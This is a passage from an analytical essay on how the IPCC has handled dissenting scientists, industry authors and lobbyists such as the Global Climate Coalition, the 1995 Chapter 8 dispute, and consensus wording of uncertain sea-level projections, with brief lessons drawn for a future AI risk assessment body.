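Christy changed his position on a secondary belief, whether the atmosphere had warmed since 1979, and the change seems to have lasted. In 2015 he told the Senate subcommittee that models showed the global atmosphere warming three times as fast as observations did, which presupposes that the atmosphere is warming.

This is still an inference from published work. The assessment may have helped change his mind, since its preface says that preparing it stimulated new research, but nobody can separate its effect from the journal article's.

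The agreement about models did not last. The 2006 report found no fundamental inconsistency between models and observations at the global scale. By 2008 Christy and three co-authors were arguing that models exaggerated warming in the tropical troposphere by a statistically significant margin, a claim that Santer and colleagues rejected in a fact sheet on the climate scientists' website RealClimate. By 2015 Christy had extended the criticism to the whole globe, although he was using newer models and a different layer of the atmosphere. The IPCC partly agreed with him in its 2021 report, accepting with medium confidence that models overestimate warming in the upper tropical troposphere.

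The 2006 executive summary also found "clear evidence of human influences on the climate system". Christy's name is on it, but in 2015 he stressed that no instrument can show why the climate changes and said that the models failed basic tests, so he may never have firmly believed this finding.

He told the senators that even if the United States stopped emitting altogether, the world would be only 0.05–0.08°C cooler after 50 years, so regulation would have no detectable effect. There is no baseline to prove that his policy views did not change, but accepting a warmer satellite record did not lead him to support limits on emissions.

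### The Energy Department's report of 2025

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published something close to the Red Team report Christy had asked for. Its authors were Christy, Spencer, Curry, the physicist Steven Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick. They argued, among other things, that warming from carbon dioxide might do less economic damage than people commonly believe.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was then proposing to repeal its "endangerment finding", the legal basis for regulating greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act. The proposal relied heavily on the new report, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Internal DOE Documents Confirm Climate Report Was Created to Justify Administration Policy*. The Union is not a neutral source, because it was suing the government over the report.

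Climate scientists responded with a 450-page critique. Dessler, one of the critics, says they found selective quotation, omission of contrary results and simple errors. He also objected that the process had no equivalent of a review editor, so the five authors could decide for themselves which criticisms to answer.

The legal challenge was about procedure. US law requires federal advisory committees to meet in public and to include more than one point of view. In its complaint, the Environmental Defense Fund (2025) alleged that the department had kept the group secret for months and filled it with people who agreed with each other. The department disbanded the group soon afterwards and argued that this made the case moot. According to Axios' *Battles aren't ending over DOE's contrarian climate science* (2025), a spokesperson promised to keep pressing for a "less ideological conversation around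 climate science".

On 30 January 2026 Judge William Young ruled that the department had broken the law, as Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026) reported. Records he had ordered the government to release showed at least 18 secret meetings, according to TribLive's *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules*. Within a week of the ruling, *Florida DOGE embraces Trump's disputed climate report* (Aton and Waldman, 2026) described how Florida's state government had cited the report to question the "so-called climate crisis". In November 2026 Dessler wrote that one of the report's five authors had told him of a revised version that responds to the criticism.

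Christy and Spencer worked on both the 2006 and the 2025 reports, which makes the two processes worth comparing.

| | 2006 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why temperature records disagreed | Climate science and the harm from warming |
| Authors | Christy, Spencer and scientists who disputed their conclusions | Five critics of mainstream climate science |
| Openness | An official advisory committee, with public comments on drafts | A group that met in secret |
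| Outside scientific criticism | National Research Council review before publication | A 450-page critique after publication |
| Result | Agreement on most of the global data | A lawsuit and continued dispute |

The mixed team may not be the reason for the difference, because the 2006 question was also much narrower and a demonstrable error in the data explained a good part of the disagreement. A mixed team asked to judge how much harm warming will do might have ended in deadlock. The comparison suggests that a dissenter can settle a technical question with opponents in one setting and still join a one-sided campaign in another. In the wider dispute, whatever convergence there was in 2006 did not last.

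### Why status can outweigh evidence

The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen spent ten years studying the US dispute and conducted more than a hundred interviews, according to a passage from her work in BigCityLib's *On Why They Deny* (2008). She paid particular attention to Frederick Seitz, William Nierenberg and Robert Jastrow, the physicists who founded the Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. Seitz was also a leading critic in the dispute over the IPCC's 1995 report.

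These men had built their careers when nuclear physicists had more prestige than any other scientists and advised presidents. They valued theory and basic research. From the 1970s the environmental movement grew, money moved to other fields, and climate modelling, which they considered inferior science, became influential. In an abstract posted on Pielke's blog (*New Paper on Climate Contrarians by Myanna Lahsen*, 2008), Lahsen suggests that they joined the campaign against climate policy partly to defend "themselves as a physicist elite". If she is right, accepting the models would have meant admitting that a field they looked down on had answered an important question without them.

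Lahsen's later work, which *Anatomy of dissent* (Curry, 2013) quotes at length, describes a milder group she calls "mainstream skeptics". These were meteorologists at universities and government laboratories who generally accepted that the world had warmed but distrusted the models. Many had lost research money as modelling expanded. Some also resented the IPCC because it had become the authority on detecting climate change after the WMO had set up a unit on the subject in the 1980s. One complained that the IPCC "doesn't aggressively seek to disprove its own hypothesis".

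That resentment fits poorly with the professional forum hypothesis, according to which prestige should attract rivals. A prestigious new body can also reduce the standing of the experts who previously spoke for a field, which gives them a reason to distrust it. An AI risk assessment body could face the same reaction from established security or statistics researchers if it relied mainly on people from newer fields.

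Lahsen's explanation rests on interviews and her reading of people's motives. She did not compare the physicists with others who lost just as much status but accepted the evidence. A motive also does not show that someone is wrong, and some modellers told her that colleagues were indeed reluctant to recognise their models' faults. Christy makes a similar argument against the other side when he says that IPCC authors had a stake in defending their earlier claims.

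### Dissenters who changed their minds

Christy, Lindzen and Seitz are a poor sample of dissenting scientists. They are well known because they kept dissenting, and politicians invited them to testify for the same reason. A scientist who quietly dropped an objection after reading an IPCC chapter would leave little trace.

Some people have publicly changed their minds. Richard Muller, a physicist at Berkeley, doubted the quality of the surface temperature records and set up a team to reanalyse them. In 2012 he announced in the *New York Times* that the warming was real and that humans were almost entirely responsible. He had changed his mind on a core question, though some critics doubted that he had ever been much of a sceptic. He did the analysis himself, outside the IPCC, so his case is better evidence for giving dissenters the data than for including them in the assessment.

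Haltinner and Sarathchandra interviewed and surveyed Americans who called themselves climate sceptics, including some former ones, and found more varied attitudes than the label suggests. But these were members of the public, who have no scientific reputation to protect. Lahsen found that few scientists had joined the firm dissenters since the late 1980s. When few new dissenters join, a field can move towards agreement as older ones retire, without anyone learning from the other side.

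A simple question might show which dissenters an assessment could persuade. In a comment on Pielke's post, Jonathan Gilligan recalled a mid-1980s proposal by Harvey Brooks, a science policy scholar, to ask each side what evidence would convince it that it was wrong. The dispute is scientific if the two sides can agree on a standard of proof, and political if they can't. Another commenter asked for hourly weather forecasts that would be 95% accurate everywhere on Earth for at least ten years. An assessment body could put Brooks's question to all its authors, including mainstream ones, before they start work, and keep the answers. Someone who sets a condition that no evidence could meet may still be a useful reviewer, but the body should not expect to change that person's mind.

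## Including industry as authors and reviewers

Companies that produce or burn fossil fuels have information that a climate assessment needs, such as what it costs to capture carbon at a power station. They also stand to lose money if governments act on the assessment. A company's scientists may accept a finding while the company goes on disputing it, a difficulty that does not arise with academic dissenters.

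### Four routes into an assessment

Industry can take part most directly by having its employees serve as authors. In the 2022 mitigation report, 6.0% of the authors worked in the private sector. While the report was still being written, DeSmog's *How Big Oil Tried to Capture the UN Intergovernmental Panel* counted four authors from major polluting companies: Chevron, Saudi Aramco, GE and Toyota. Some held senior posts. According to *Worth* magazine, a Saudi Aramco employee was one of two coordinating lead authors of the chapter on cross-sector perspectives, and a Chevron employee was review editor for the chapter on energy systems.

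Counting authors by employer misses some ties to industry. Brian Fisher, an Australian public servant, was a lead author for the 1995 report. Drilled, a climate news outlet, reports that a steering committee including Exxon, Mobil and Texaco partly funded his modelling work.

Becoming an expert reviewer is much easier than becoming an author. Anyone who declares relevant expertise can register to comment on the drafts, including people employed or funded by an affected industry. The IPCC publishes the comments and the authors' replies after the report is finished.

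Companies can also attend sessions as observers, usually through a trade association. In 1990 the rules for observers were loose, and *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) reports that they could speak and suggest wording. Brian Flannery, an Exxon scientist representing an oil industry association, did so when governments were approving the summary of the first report. The draft said that stabilising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would require emissions cuts of 60–80%. Flannery argued that this needed clarification because of uncertainties about how carbon behaves in the climate system. Jeremy Leggett, an eyewitness, reports that climatologists from three countries replied, that nobody agreed with Flannery, and that the IPCC ignored his advice.

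At the equivalent session for the 1995 report, a co-chair asked observers to leave the floor to governments, but one of them, the contrarian scientist S. Fred Singer, still raised several points.

The remaining route is to lobby governments, whose delegates can object to the text. *The 1995 IPCC Report* (Edwards and Schneider, 1997) reports that Saudi delegates at that same session often objected soon after receiving notes from an industry lobbyist. Restricting observers may therefore shift some of their influence to lobbying, which is harder to see.

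### What the Global Climate Coalition said in private

The lobbyist represented the Global Climate Coalition (GCC), the largest American industry group opposing limits on emissions. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) traces its history from 1989, when the National Association of Manufacturers set it up with 16 member organisations. Membership peaked at 79 in 1991. Electric utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries made up about 45% of members on average, and oil and gas about 15%. Most of the major oil and car companies had left by the time the GCC disbanded in 2002.

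DeSmog found that the GCC spent $182,650 from 1994 to 1996 on an "IPCC tracker fund", which paid for company scientists to attend meetings and report on the findings. An advertising campaign that the GCC and other trade associations launched against the Kyoto climate treaty in 1997 cost $13 million, about 70 times as much.

GCC members also nominated people as IPCC authors and proposed wording. According to the GCC's own minutes, the IPCC accepted the group's suggested language for technical papers "almost in its entirety" after several countries supported it. The IPCC told DeSmog that technical papers only use material from its full assessments, so the GCC probably gained little.

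#### The draft primer

In December 1995 the GCC's science committee circulated a draft guide to climate science by Lenny Bernstein, a Mobil scientist who co-chaired the committee. The draft became public through lawsuits over car emissions, and Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer* reproduces its main points. Bernstein wrote that the science behind the greenhouse effect, including the possible influence of human emissions on the climate, "is well established and cannot be denied".

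He also reviewed the "contrarian theories" that attributed warming to other causes or predicted very little of it. He wrote that they raised interesting questions but offered no "convincing arguments" against the standard account. He found the work of Patrick Michaels and Richard Lindzen unconvincing. That same month, a GCC bulletin cited both men in support of natural warming.

Minutes on Climate Files show that the committee removed the section on contrarian theories at its meeting in January 1996. A few months later, the GCC told the public that climate change was "part of a natural warming trend", according to the Climate Investigations Center's *The Global Climate Coalition* (2019). The center, which runs the Climate Files archive, criticizes the industry, but the documents themselves support its account of this episode.

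They do not show that the GCC's scientists privately agreed with everything in the IPCC report. Bernstein's draft accepted that emissions could change the climate but held that the IPCC had gone too far in saying that human influence was already discernible. The GCC also made some of the committee's conclusions public. In 2009 the *New York Times* reported that the GCC had ignored its own scientists, then had to publish a correction. As SEJournal explains, the reporter had overlooked a later GCC paper that acknowledged a consensus that greenhouse gases could contribute to warming. The GCC distributed that paper in 1998, and some version of it may have existed by 1995. But that paper also left out the criticism of contrarian theories, so the GCC's private and public statements still differ on that subject.

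#### Company scientists and company policy

The primer is good evidence of what one company scientist was prepared to tell his colleagues, but it isn't evidence that the IPCC changed his mind, because nobody recorded his views before he started following its work. He may have accepted the basic science for years before that.

Even if he had learned it from the IPCC, the GCC did not change its policy accordingly. Scientists on an industry committee can recommend a text, but the members who fund the organisation decide what it publishes. Claims that company scientists learned something and claims that company policy changed therefore need separate evidence. A company can also change policy without anyone learning anything, for example because its customers or shareholders have lost patience.

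Brulle doubts that the GCC's position ever depended on the science. "It was always about delay," he told The Intercept in *Documents Show How Polluting Industries Mobilized to Block Climate Action*. His history of the group supports this reading. Within weeks of its founding, the GCC published a study claiming that a proposed 20% cut in emissions would raise household power costs by 15%. The GCC could have kept using that argument even if every scientific doubt had disappeared.

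### The dispute over Chapter 8

The GCC's most serious clash with the IPCC was over Chapter 8 of the 1995 report, which asked whether scientists could already detect human influence on the climate. Benjamin Santer was the chapter's lead author. Paul Edwards, who studied the relationship between science and politics, and Stephen Schneider, a climatologist, give the fullest account of the clash, but they were not neutral. Schneider helped to negotiate the chapter's text and signed a letter defending Santer.

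#### The Madrid session and the edits

In July 1995 Santer presented the evidence to about six dozen scientists, including John Christy, in Asheville, North Carolina, and they discussed it for hours. New model simulations included both greenhouse gases and sulphate particles from burning coal and oil, which cool parts of the planet. Adding the particles made the simulated pattern of warming match observations better. The meeting changed some of the chapter's wording but few of its basic conclusions.

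Delegates from 96 countries met in Madrid that November. Several, mostly from oil exporters and poorer countries, objected to the chapter, and the Kenyan delegate proposed dropping it. The chair asked the objectors to form a group with the authors and work out new language. Saudi Arabia had led the opposition but sent nobody to the group.

The Kenyan delegate did attend, and sat next to Schneider. He was a trained scientist, and he asked about the models, data and statistical tests over several hours. When the Saudis objected again in the full session, he said the chapter was now well written and that he had no objection to including it. He later told Schneider he was not sure his government would approve.

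This is one of the few accounts of someone changing position during an IPCC session because of what he heard there. It comes from the memory of Schneider, who helped persuade the delegate. The delegate also said that the honesty and openness of the debate convinced him, which is not quite the same as being convinced that humans were changing the climate.

Santer revised the chapter in early December in response to written reviews and comments made in Madrid. John Houghton, co-chair of Working Group I, had authorised the changes. Santer also removed a concluding summary because no other chapter had one. Nobody reviewed the chapter again before the full panel accepted it later that month.

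#### The accusations and the reply

In May 1996 the GCC circulated a memo accusing the IPCC of "scientific cleansing", and *Energy Daily* reported the memo's claims. On 12 June the *Wall Street Journal* published an article by Frederick Seitz, a physicist and co-founder of the Marshall Institute. He called the edits the most "disturbing corruption of the peer-review process" he had seen, and said they had removed signs of scientists' scepticism. He had not attended the meetings or asked Santer for an explanation. Singer went further in a letter to the newspaper and said someone had tampered with the chapter for political purposes.

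Santer and about 40 colleagues replied that the edits followed the rules, which required authors to respond to comments. The IPCC's leaders pointed out that the US government's review had asked that the chapter be changed after the Madrid meeting. No government supported the complaint.

*Nature* also mostly sided with the IPCC. Its editorial called the GCC's analysis politically motivated and generally false, but added that the edits might have subtly favoured arguments that agreed with the report's main conclusions. Brulle quotes an IPCC official who considered the GCC's campaign "totally ineffective", but the campaign kept Santer from his research for most of a summer.

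#### What was wrong with the rules

Edwards and Schneider conclude that Santer broke no rule, and that the rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes to a chapter after governments had accepted it. The chapter's authors had followed an informal custom that everyone inside the IPCC understood, but the IPCC's critics could plausibly read the written rules another way. Edwards and Schneider consider the accusation a smokescreen, but one that exposed a real flaw.

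They did not want governments to approve the final chapters as well. Scientists often make small corrections after peer review, and another round would have added delay without much improving the science. The IPCC needed a clear point at which editing had to stop.

The 1999 revision of the rules restricted what authors may change after acceptance, made them list the changes, and introduced review editors. These rules would probably have shortened the dispute over Santer's chapter, because he could have pointed to a list of edits and an independent check, but they would not have persuaded people who opposed the chapter's conclusion.

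### Why BP left and Exxon stayed

BP's departure from the GCC is the most promising case of corporate learning. Many accounts, including Beder's *BP Climatewash*, date it to 1997, but Brulle dates it to October 1996. The later date probably became common because BP's chief executive, John Browne, gave a famous speech at Stanford University in May 1997.

The earlier date slightly favors an explanation based on learning. It puts the departure ten months after governments accepted the IPCC's finding of a discernible human influence on climate, and only a few months after the GCC attacked the chapter that supported it. A company that took the finding seriously would have had good reason to leave.

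Browne cited both evidence and public opinion to explain the decision. In *Positive action by industry needed on global climate change, BP says* (Browne, 1997), he says the time to consider policy is when the link between greenhouse gases and climate change "cannot be discounted" and society takes it seriously. The IPCC report bears on the first condition, while the second is political. Browne argued that a company should act before the evidence became conclusive, which is a change in the standard of proof as much as a change of belief.

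BP later described its position as the result of "a long learning process" over several decades, as quoted in DeSmog's *This is What Happened When Former BP Boss Lord Browne Called*. This is BP's own flattering account, and decades of learning cannot be credited to one IPCC report. The same article says the speech permanently divided BP's senior political advisers, so not all of Browne's colleagues shared whatever he had come to believe.

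There were commercial attractions too. In 1998 BP promised to cut its own emissions to 10% below their 1990 level by 2010, partly by improving efficiency and ending gas flaring. The target left out emissions from customers burning its oil and gas, so BP could meet it without selling less of either. Beder notes that BP gained a reputation as environmentally progressive. Exxon's Flannery took a similar view of his competitors, though he had an obvious interest in doing so. He told van den Hove, Le Menestrel and de Bettignies, for *Should Business Influence the Science and Politics of Global Environmental Change?* (2001), that BP's and Shell's motives were "mainly of a political nature".

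BP also kept ties to the rest of the industry. In the autumn of 1996, around the time it left the GCC, its chief environmental adviser helped two Exxon employees organise a symposium in Paris on the economics of a climate treaty. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2025) says that BP has since weakened its emissions target and dropped a plan to cut oil and gas production by 40% by 2030. Both the original commitments and their reversal are weak evidence of what the company believed.

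The IPCC report probably made membership of the GCC more embarrassing and may have helped Browne justify leaving. No available evidence shows that it changed what he or his colleagues thought about the climate. Board papers from 1995 to 1997 might show whether it did.

#### Exxon's longer involvement

Exxon had access to the same reports and more experience of climate research. *Exxon Sowed Doubt About Climate Science for Decades by Stressing Uncertainty* (Hasemyer and Cushman, 2015) used company documents to show that Exxon's scientists had warned executives about carbon dioxide since the late 1970s. In 1985 Flannery, an Exxon scientist, co-wrote a chapter of a government report that projected up to 6°C of warming by 2100 if emissions continued unchecked. He was an observer at the 1990 IPCC session and later a lead author for the 2001 report.

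Few people from industry can have had more contact with mainstream climate scientists than those from Exxon. Yet BP changed its policy first, which suggests that contact alone does not change company policy. In 1997, Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, falsely told an audience that the Earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier.

Exxon's tone softened from about the end of 1998. Flannery wrote in 1999 that climate change was "a legitimate concern", and the company began to argue mainly about costs and technology. By then the US Senate had voted 95–0 against any treaty that spared developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. Exxon could concede part of the science because it no longer needed to dispute the science to stop the treaty.

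Flannery's time as an author did not end Exxon's hostility to the IPCC. Early in 2001 the company's chief lobbyist asked the White House to replace several officials who worked on the assessments. He wanted Christy to lead the American scientific contribution and Lindzen to review US submissions. Hasemyer and Cushman report that Exxon also persuaded the White House to block the reappointment of the IPCC's chair. In 2002 Exxon still complained in a paper of the IPCC's "all-too-apparent bias" towards playing down uncertainty. Nobody has measured how being an author affected Flannery's own beliefs.

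Ford gave a more direct account of learning than either oil company. It left the GCC in 1999, and in its 2001 climate report it said that it had questioned the science in the early 1990s but later "started listening", citing the scientific consensus. Like the oil companies' accounts, this is a company's own explanation, given afterwards. Shareholder resolutions and an environmental campaign were putting pressure on GCC members at the time, and a GCC official recalled that many firms lost interest once they expected the Kyoto treaty to fail in the Senate.

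### The ozone treaty's technology panels

Industry experts played a more useful part in the assessments for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), by the legal scholar Edward Parson, tells this history. From 1989, governments used technology panels to find out how quickly each industry could stop using the chemicals. Separate committees covered refrigeration, foams, solvents, fire extinguishers and other uses, and many of their members were engineers from companies that made or used the products.

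The committees judged whether a particular substitute would work, how soon it would be available and which uses had no alternative yet. They did not have to decide whether ozone depletion was serious or how strict the treaty should be. Parson considers the committees' judgements about substitutes a major reason governments could tighten the treaty so quickly.

Electronics manufacturers, for example, used a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) to clean circuit boards. An engineer who doubted that a water-based cleaner would work could see test results from a colleague at another company and try the cleaner in their own factory. Such a disagreement concerns a secondary belief, and an experiment can settle it within months, whereas no factory test could have settled whether human influence on the climate was discernible.

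The engineers also had a commercial interest in getting the answer right. Governments had already agreed to restrict the chemicals, so a company that relied on them needed to know what the replacements would be. Its engineers could learn from other committee members and bring that knowledge back to the company. The companies' interests also differed. A manufacturer with a new substitute might exaggerate its merits, but customers who would have to use it had good reason to object. Members of the GCC, by contrast, mostly stood to lose from the same finding, so none of them had much reason to correct the others.

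Companies adopted methods that some had thought impractical, which is evidence of learning about technology. Adoption does not measure individual beliefs, and the engineers did not need to change their minds about environmental regulation.

Andresen, Baral and colleagues (2018) give less credit to the design of such bodies in *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*. They compared six environmental agreements and found that design matters but is seldom decisive. Advice has more effect when political conflict is low and the science is certain, and ozone depletion involved much less conflict and uncertainty than climate change. They would leave international assessments to scientists and let other interested parties lobby later. That would keep industry's biases out of the text, but in the ozone case it would also have excluded the engineers who knew which substitutes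 worked.

The two views are easier to reconcile if independent scientists judge how serious a risk is and company engineers help judge which precautions are feasible. An AI risk assessment body, which would depend on companies for much of its evidence, could divide the work the same way. For instance, company engineers might assess whether a safeguard slows a model down, while others judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

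### Disclosure, written replies and limits on roles

The IPCC has had a conflict-of-interest policy since 2011. Authors and review editors must fill in disclosure forms, but the IPCC does not publish them. Julia Steinberger, an author of the 2022 mitigation report, told Worth that contributions from oil industry employees were an untenable conflict even though nobody had hidden them. Jonathan Lynn, then the IPCC's head of communications, replied to similar concerns in DeSmog that one author could hardly impose an unsupported view on a large team. He is probably right about an ordinary author, but the argument is weaker for coordinating lead authors and review editors, who have more power over a chapter.

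Disclosure should cover more than the current employer. According to the Climate Investigations Center, 45 people at the 1996 UN climate conference had ties to the GCC, but only 28 registered as its representatives. The other 17 registered with eight other organisations. A public form listing research funding, consulting, shareholdings and membership of industry committees would have exposed most of these connections. Reviewers and observers should complete it too, and authors should update it whenever something changes.

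The following limits would let a body use industry's knowledge while keeping companies from judging their own case. They are inferences from the climate and ozone examples, and no assessment has tested them together.

| Role | What a company employee could do | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Write about costs, engineering and feasibility | Rivals, customers and independent experts on the same team |
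| Coordinating lead author or review editor | Serve only where the employer has no direct stake | The body checks interests before appointment |
| Reviewer | Comment on any chapter | Publication of each comment, its sponsor and the reply |
| Observer | Propose wording in writing before a session | Publication of all proposals |
| Lobbyist of governments | Advise delegates | Delegates disclose text that a company or trade group drafted |

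When authors reply to a comment in writing, they should cite the evidence against it if they reject it, or show what changed in the text if they accept it. The body also needs a published closing date for edits and a public list of any later changes, to avoid repeating the argument over Chapter 8.

It should also ask companies for their internal technical assessments rather than rely on trade associations to summarise them. Someone who read only the GCC's bulletins would not have known that its science committee's co-chair found the contrarian theories unconvincing. Companies may refuse, or start writing internal documents with publication in mind, so confidential interviews with their scientists would be a useful check.

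To detect capture, an assessment body could borrow a method from the GCC. Climate Files' *1996 GCC STAC October Meeting Minutes* describes how the GCC's science committee compared its recommendations with official climate documents and marked where its suggestions appeared. The body could do the same for every sponsor after each draft. A high acceptance rate would not prove capture by itself, since engineers are often right about their own equipment. It would be more worrying if nearly all the accepted comments weakened the findings and cited no new evidence, or if several apparently independent reviewers submitted the same sentence. Another bad sign would be a feasibility chapter whose industry authors all sold the same product and whose team included none of its buyers.

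## Wording uncertain findings by consensus, and the cost to accuracy

Once reviewers have commented, a chapter's authors have to agree on what to write, often on questions where published studies conflict. Governments have not yet approved anything, so any loss of accuracy at this stage comes from the scientists themselves. Contrarian scientists have long accused IPCC authors of exaggerating. Other critics, including some IPCC authors, argue that the need to agree leads authors to understate the worst risks.

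### From conflicting studies to one range

IPCC authors express uncertainty in calibrated language, which uses fixed words for stated levels of probability or confidence. *Part IV* of De Pryck and Hulme's edited book on the IPCC (2022) includes a short history of this language. In 1990 only Working Group I used such terms, and for the 2007 report each working group could still choose its own approach. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) introduced common rules, and the Panel urged authors to follow it.

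The authors start by judging the evidence (its type, amount, quality and consistency) and how far experts agree about it. From these judgements they derive a level of confidence, from very low to very high. If they can also put a probability on the finding, they choose a likelihood term:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
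| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The two scales can appear together. ConservationBytes' *Even the IPCC undersells the climate emergency* (2019) cites the IPCC's finding, in its fifth assessment, that it was very likely, with high confidence, that 1983–2012 was the Northern Hemisphere's warmest 30-year period for 800 years. "Very likely" means a probability of 90% or more, and "high confidence" means the IPCC judged the evidence behind that figure to be good.

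Choosing a range takes more judgement when studies conflict. The IPCC's 2013 sea-level chapter assessed two main kinds of model. Process-based models use physics to calculate each contribution to sea level, such as melting glaciers and the expansion of warming seawater. Semi-empirical models assume that the past relationship between temperature and sea level will continue. Their projections for 2100 ranged from 0.17 to 2.05 metres.

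*Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (Garner, Weiss and colleagues, 2018), which covers 74 studies, describes how IPCC authors projected sea-level rise for late in the century. They had low confidence in the semi-empirical models, so they took their range, 0.26–0.82 metres, from the process-based ones. About 90% of the model results fell inside such ranges, but the authors called the range only "likely" because the models might share faults. This left a chance of up to one in three that the rise would fall outside the range. They also said that the collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could add several tenths of a metre more, but gave no probability.

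De Pryck and Hulme note that few researchers have systematically studied how an author team reaches consensus, and that observers disagree about whether the result is the least that everyone can accept or a fair picture of the full range of opinion. In its guidance for the sixth assessment, the IPCC asked authors to seek the "full range of views" but did not explain how.

The rules also encourage authors to choose "key findings" that have strong evidence and fairly high confidence. A poorly understood danger may therefore appear only in the body of a chapter, even if it would do the most harm.

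### The argument that scientists avoid drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists err "on the side of least drama", demanding more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones. Scientists value restraint and lack of emotion, so a colleague loses more respect for predicting a disaster that never comes than for failing to predict a real one. Standard statistical tests also limit false alarms more strictly than missed effects.

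One of their examples is from February 1992, when NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would issue no more press releases on the matter until it had "a complete story to tell".

Fear of political attack would be a simpler explanation, but Brysse and colleagues accept it only as a partial one. One IPCC contributor told them that the attacks on Benjamin Santer had made later authors more careful. But Brysse and colleagues point out that geologists also resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too dramatic, even though no industry had a stake in that debate.

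Their most direct evidence about the IPCC comes from interviews. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said that scientists' best guesses for many outcomes were "actually worse than those in the report". Neil Harris, a contributing author to two IPCC reports, thought every report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. But nobody recorded IPCC authors' private estimates at the time, so nobody can check whether they were higher than the published ones. The climatologist James Hansen (2007) made a similar argument in an earlier essay. He suspected that scientists who played down the dangers did better at winning research money, but he offered this as an impression.

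Brysse and colleagues also suspect that groups avoid drama more than individuals do, which would make an assessment more cautious than its authors. In *Pathways to deliberative capacity*, Berg and Lidskog (2018) reviewed research on the IPCC and found related criticisms. One is that subjects on which authors can't agree get too little attention. Another is that the search for a common position favours a single framing of the problem, with average global temperature as the main measure of risk.

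### The sea-level range of 2007

The best-documented dispute over a consensus estimate concerns the 2007 report. In the decade before it, scientists had observed parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than models could reproduce. The authors had at least four options:

- use the models anyway and explain their faults
- present several simpler estimates side by side
- describe their figures as a probable lower bound
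- add up the contributions they could calculate well, and assume that ice would go on flowing into the sea at about its recent rate

They chose the last option and published a range of 0.18–0.59 metres of sea-level rise by the end of the century. The upper end was 0.29 metres lower than in 2001, even though new observations gave more reason to worry about the ice.

| IPCC report | Projected rise by about 2100 | What the range covers |
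|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.31–1.10 m | Extremes across all emissions scenarios |
| 1995 | 0.13–0.94 m | Extremes across all emissions scenarios |
| 2001 | 0.09–0.88 m | Extremes across all emissions scenarios |
| 2007 | 0.18–0.59 m | Central 90% for each scenario, without faster ice flow |
| 2013 | 0.26–0.82 m | "Likely" range for each scenario, with some faster ice flow |
| 2021 | 0.28–1.01 m | "Likely" range for each scenario, with some faster ice flow |

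Part of the drop in 2007 came from the change in definition, since a range covering the central 90% is narrower than one covering the extremes. The summary also disclosed the omission, stating that faster ice flow could add 0.1–0.2 metres to the upper figures if it grew in proportion to warming, and that larger values were possible. A careful reader could have added 0.2 metres to the top of the range and arrived at almost 0.8 metres.

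Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that an emphasis on consensus draws attention to the expected outcome, and that the published number then becomes an anchor in policymakers' minds. In extracts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, they complain that the IPCC's 2007 figures made sea-level rise look less uncertain and less dangerous than it had in 2001. The 2007 summary did not mention the West Antarctic ice sheet, which holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres.

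They saw the same pattern in other assessments. Before 1985, models of the ozone layer left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of particles because most researchers thought them unimportant. Some scientists were concerned about the omission, but assessments played it down until the ozone hole appeared. The missing reactions turned out to explain the hole.

Others objected to the 2007 range when it came out, or even before. Angus (2007) collected some of their reactions on a campaign site. Bob Correll, who chaired an assessment of the Arctic climate, had warned that any figure below a metre would "not be a fair reflection of what we know". These complaints seem to be a counterexample for Brysse and colleagues, who knew of no case comparable to the ozone affair in which environmentalists had criticised scientists for too little drama. Authors face pressure from more than one side, though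 nobody attacked the sea-level authors as personally as industry groups had attacked Santer.

Several of the authors told Brysse and colleagues that they had made the best judgement they could with the information they had. Some of the newer estimates had not yet been peer reviewed. *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter to *Science*, called several of Oppenheimer and colleagues' statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the authors to understate the risk.

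The authors had good reasons not to invent a number for a process they could not model. Their separate decision to give the incomplete range such prominence is harder to defend. They could have called the range a probable lower bound, an option they considered.

The 2013 report raised the projected range of sea-level rise, mainly because it included more rapid changes in the ice sheets. Its "likely" range for 2100 under the highest emissions already reached 0.98 metres. The Antarctic Environments Portal gives the current projection as 0.28–1.01 metres, so the main change in 2021 was in how the IPCC presented the extremes. The IPCC wrote that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions, and it kept this low-confidence outcome separate from the "likely" range.

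Garner and colleagues found that most upper estimates from individual studies of high emissions exceed the IPCC's. This does not prove that consensus lowered the IPCC's figures, because many of those studies report the 95th percentile, whereas the top of a "likely" range is roughly the 83rd. The upper estimates would therefore differ even if all the scientists agreed. Garner and colleagues mention this explanation and also suggest that the models the IPCC trusted most may respond too weakly to changes in the ice.

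### How the IPCC's projections turned out

If IPCC authors generally understate climate change, observations should keep exceeding their projections. In 2007 the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues compared the IPCC's 2001 report with measurements. According to Brysse and colleagues, the report had projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006.

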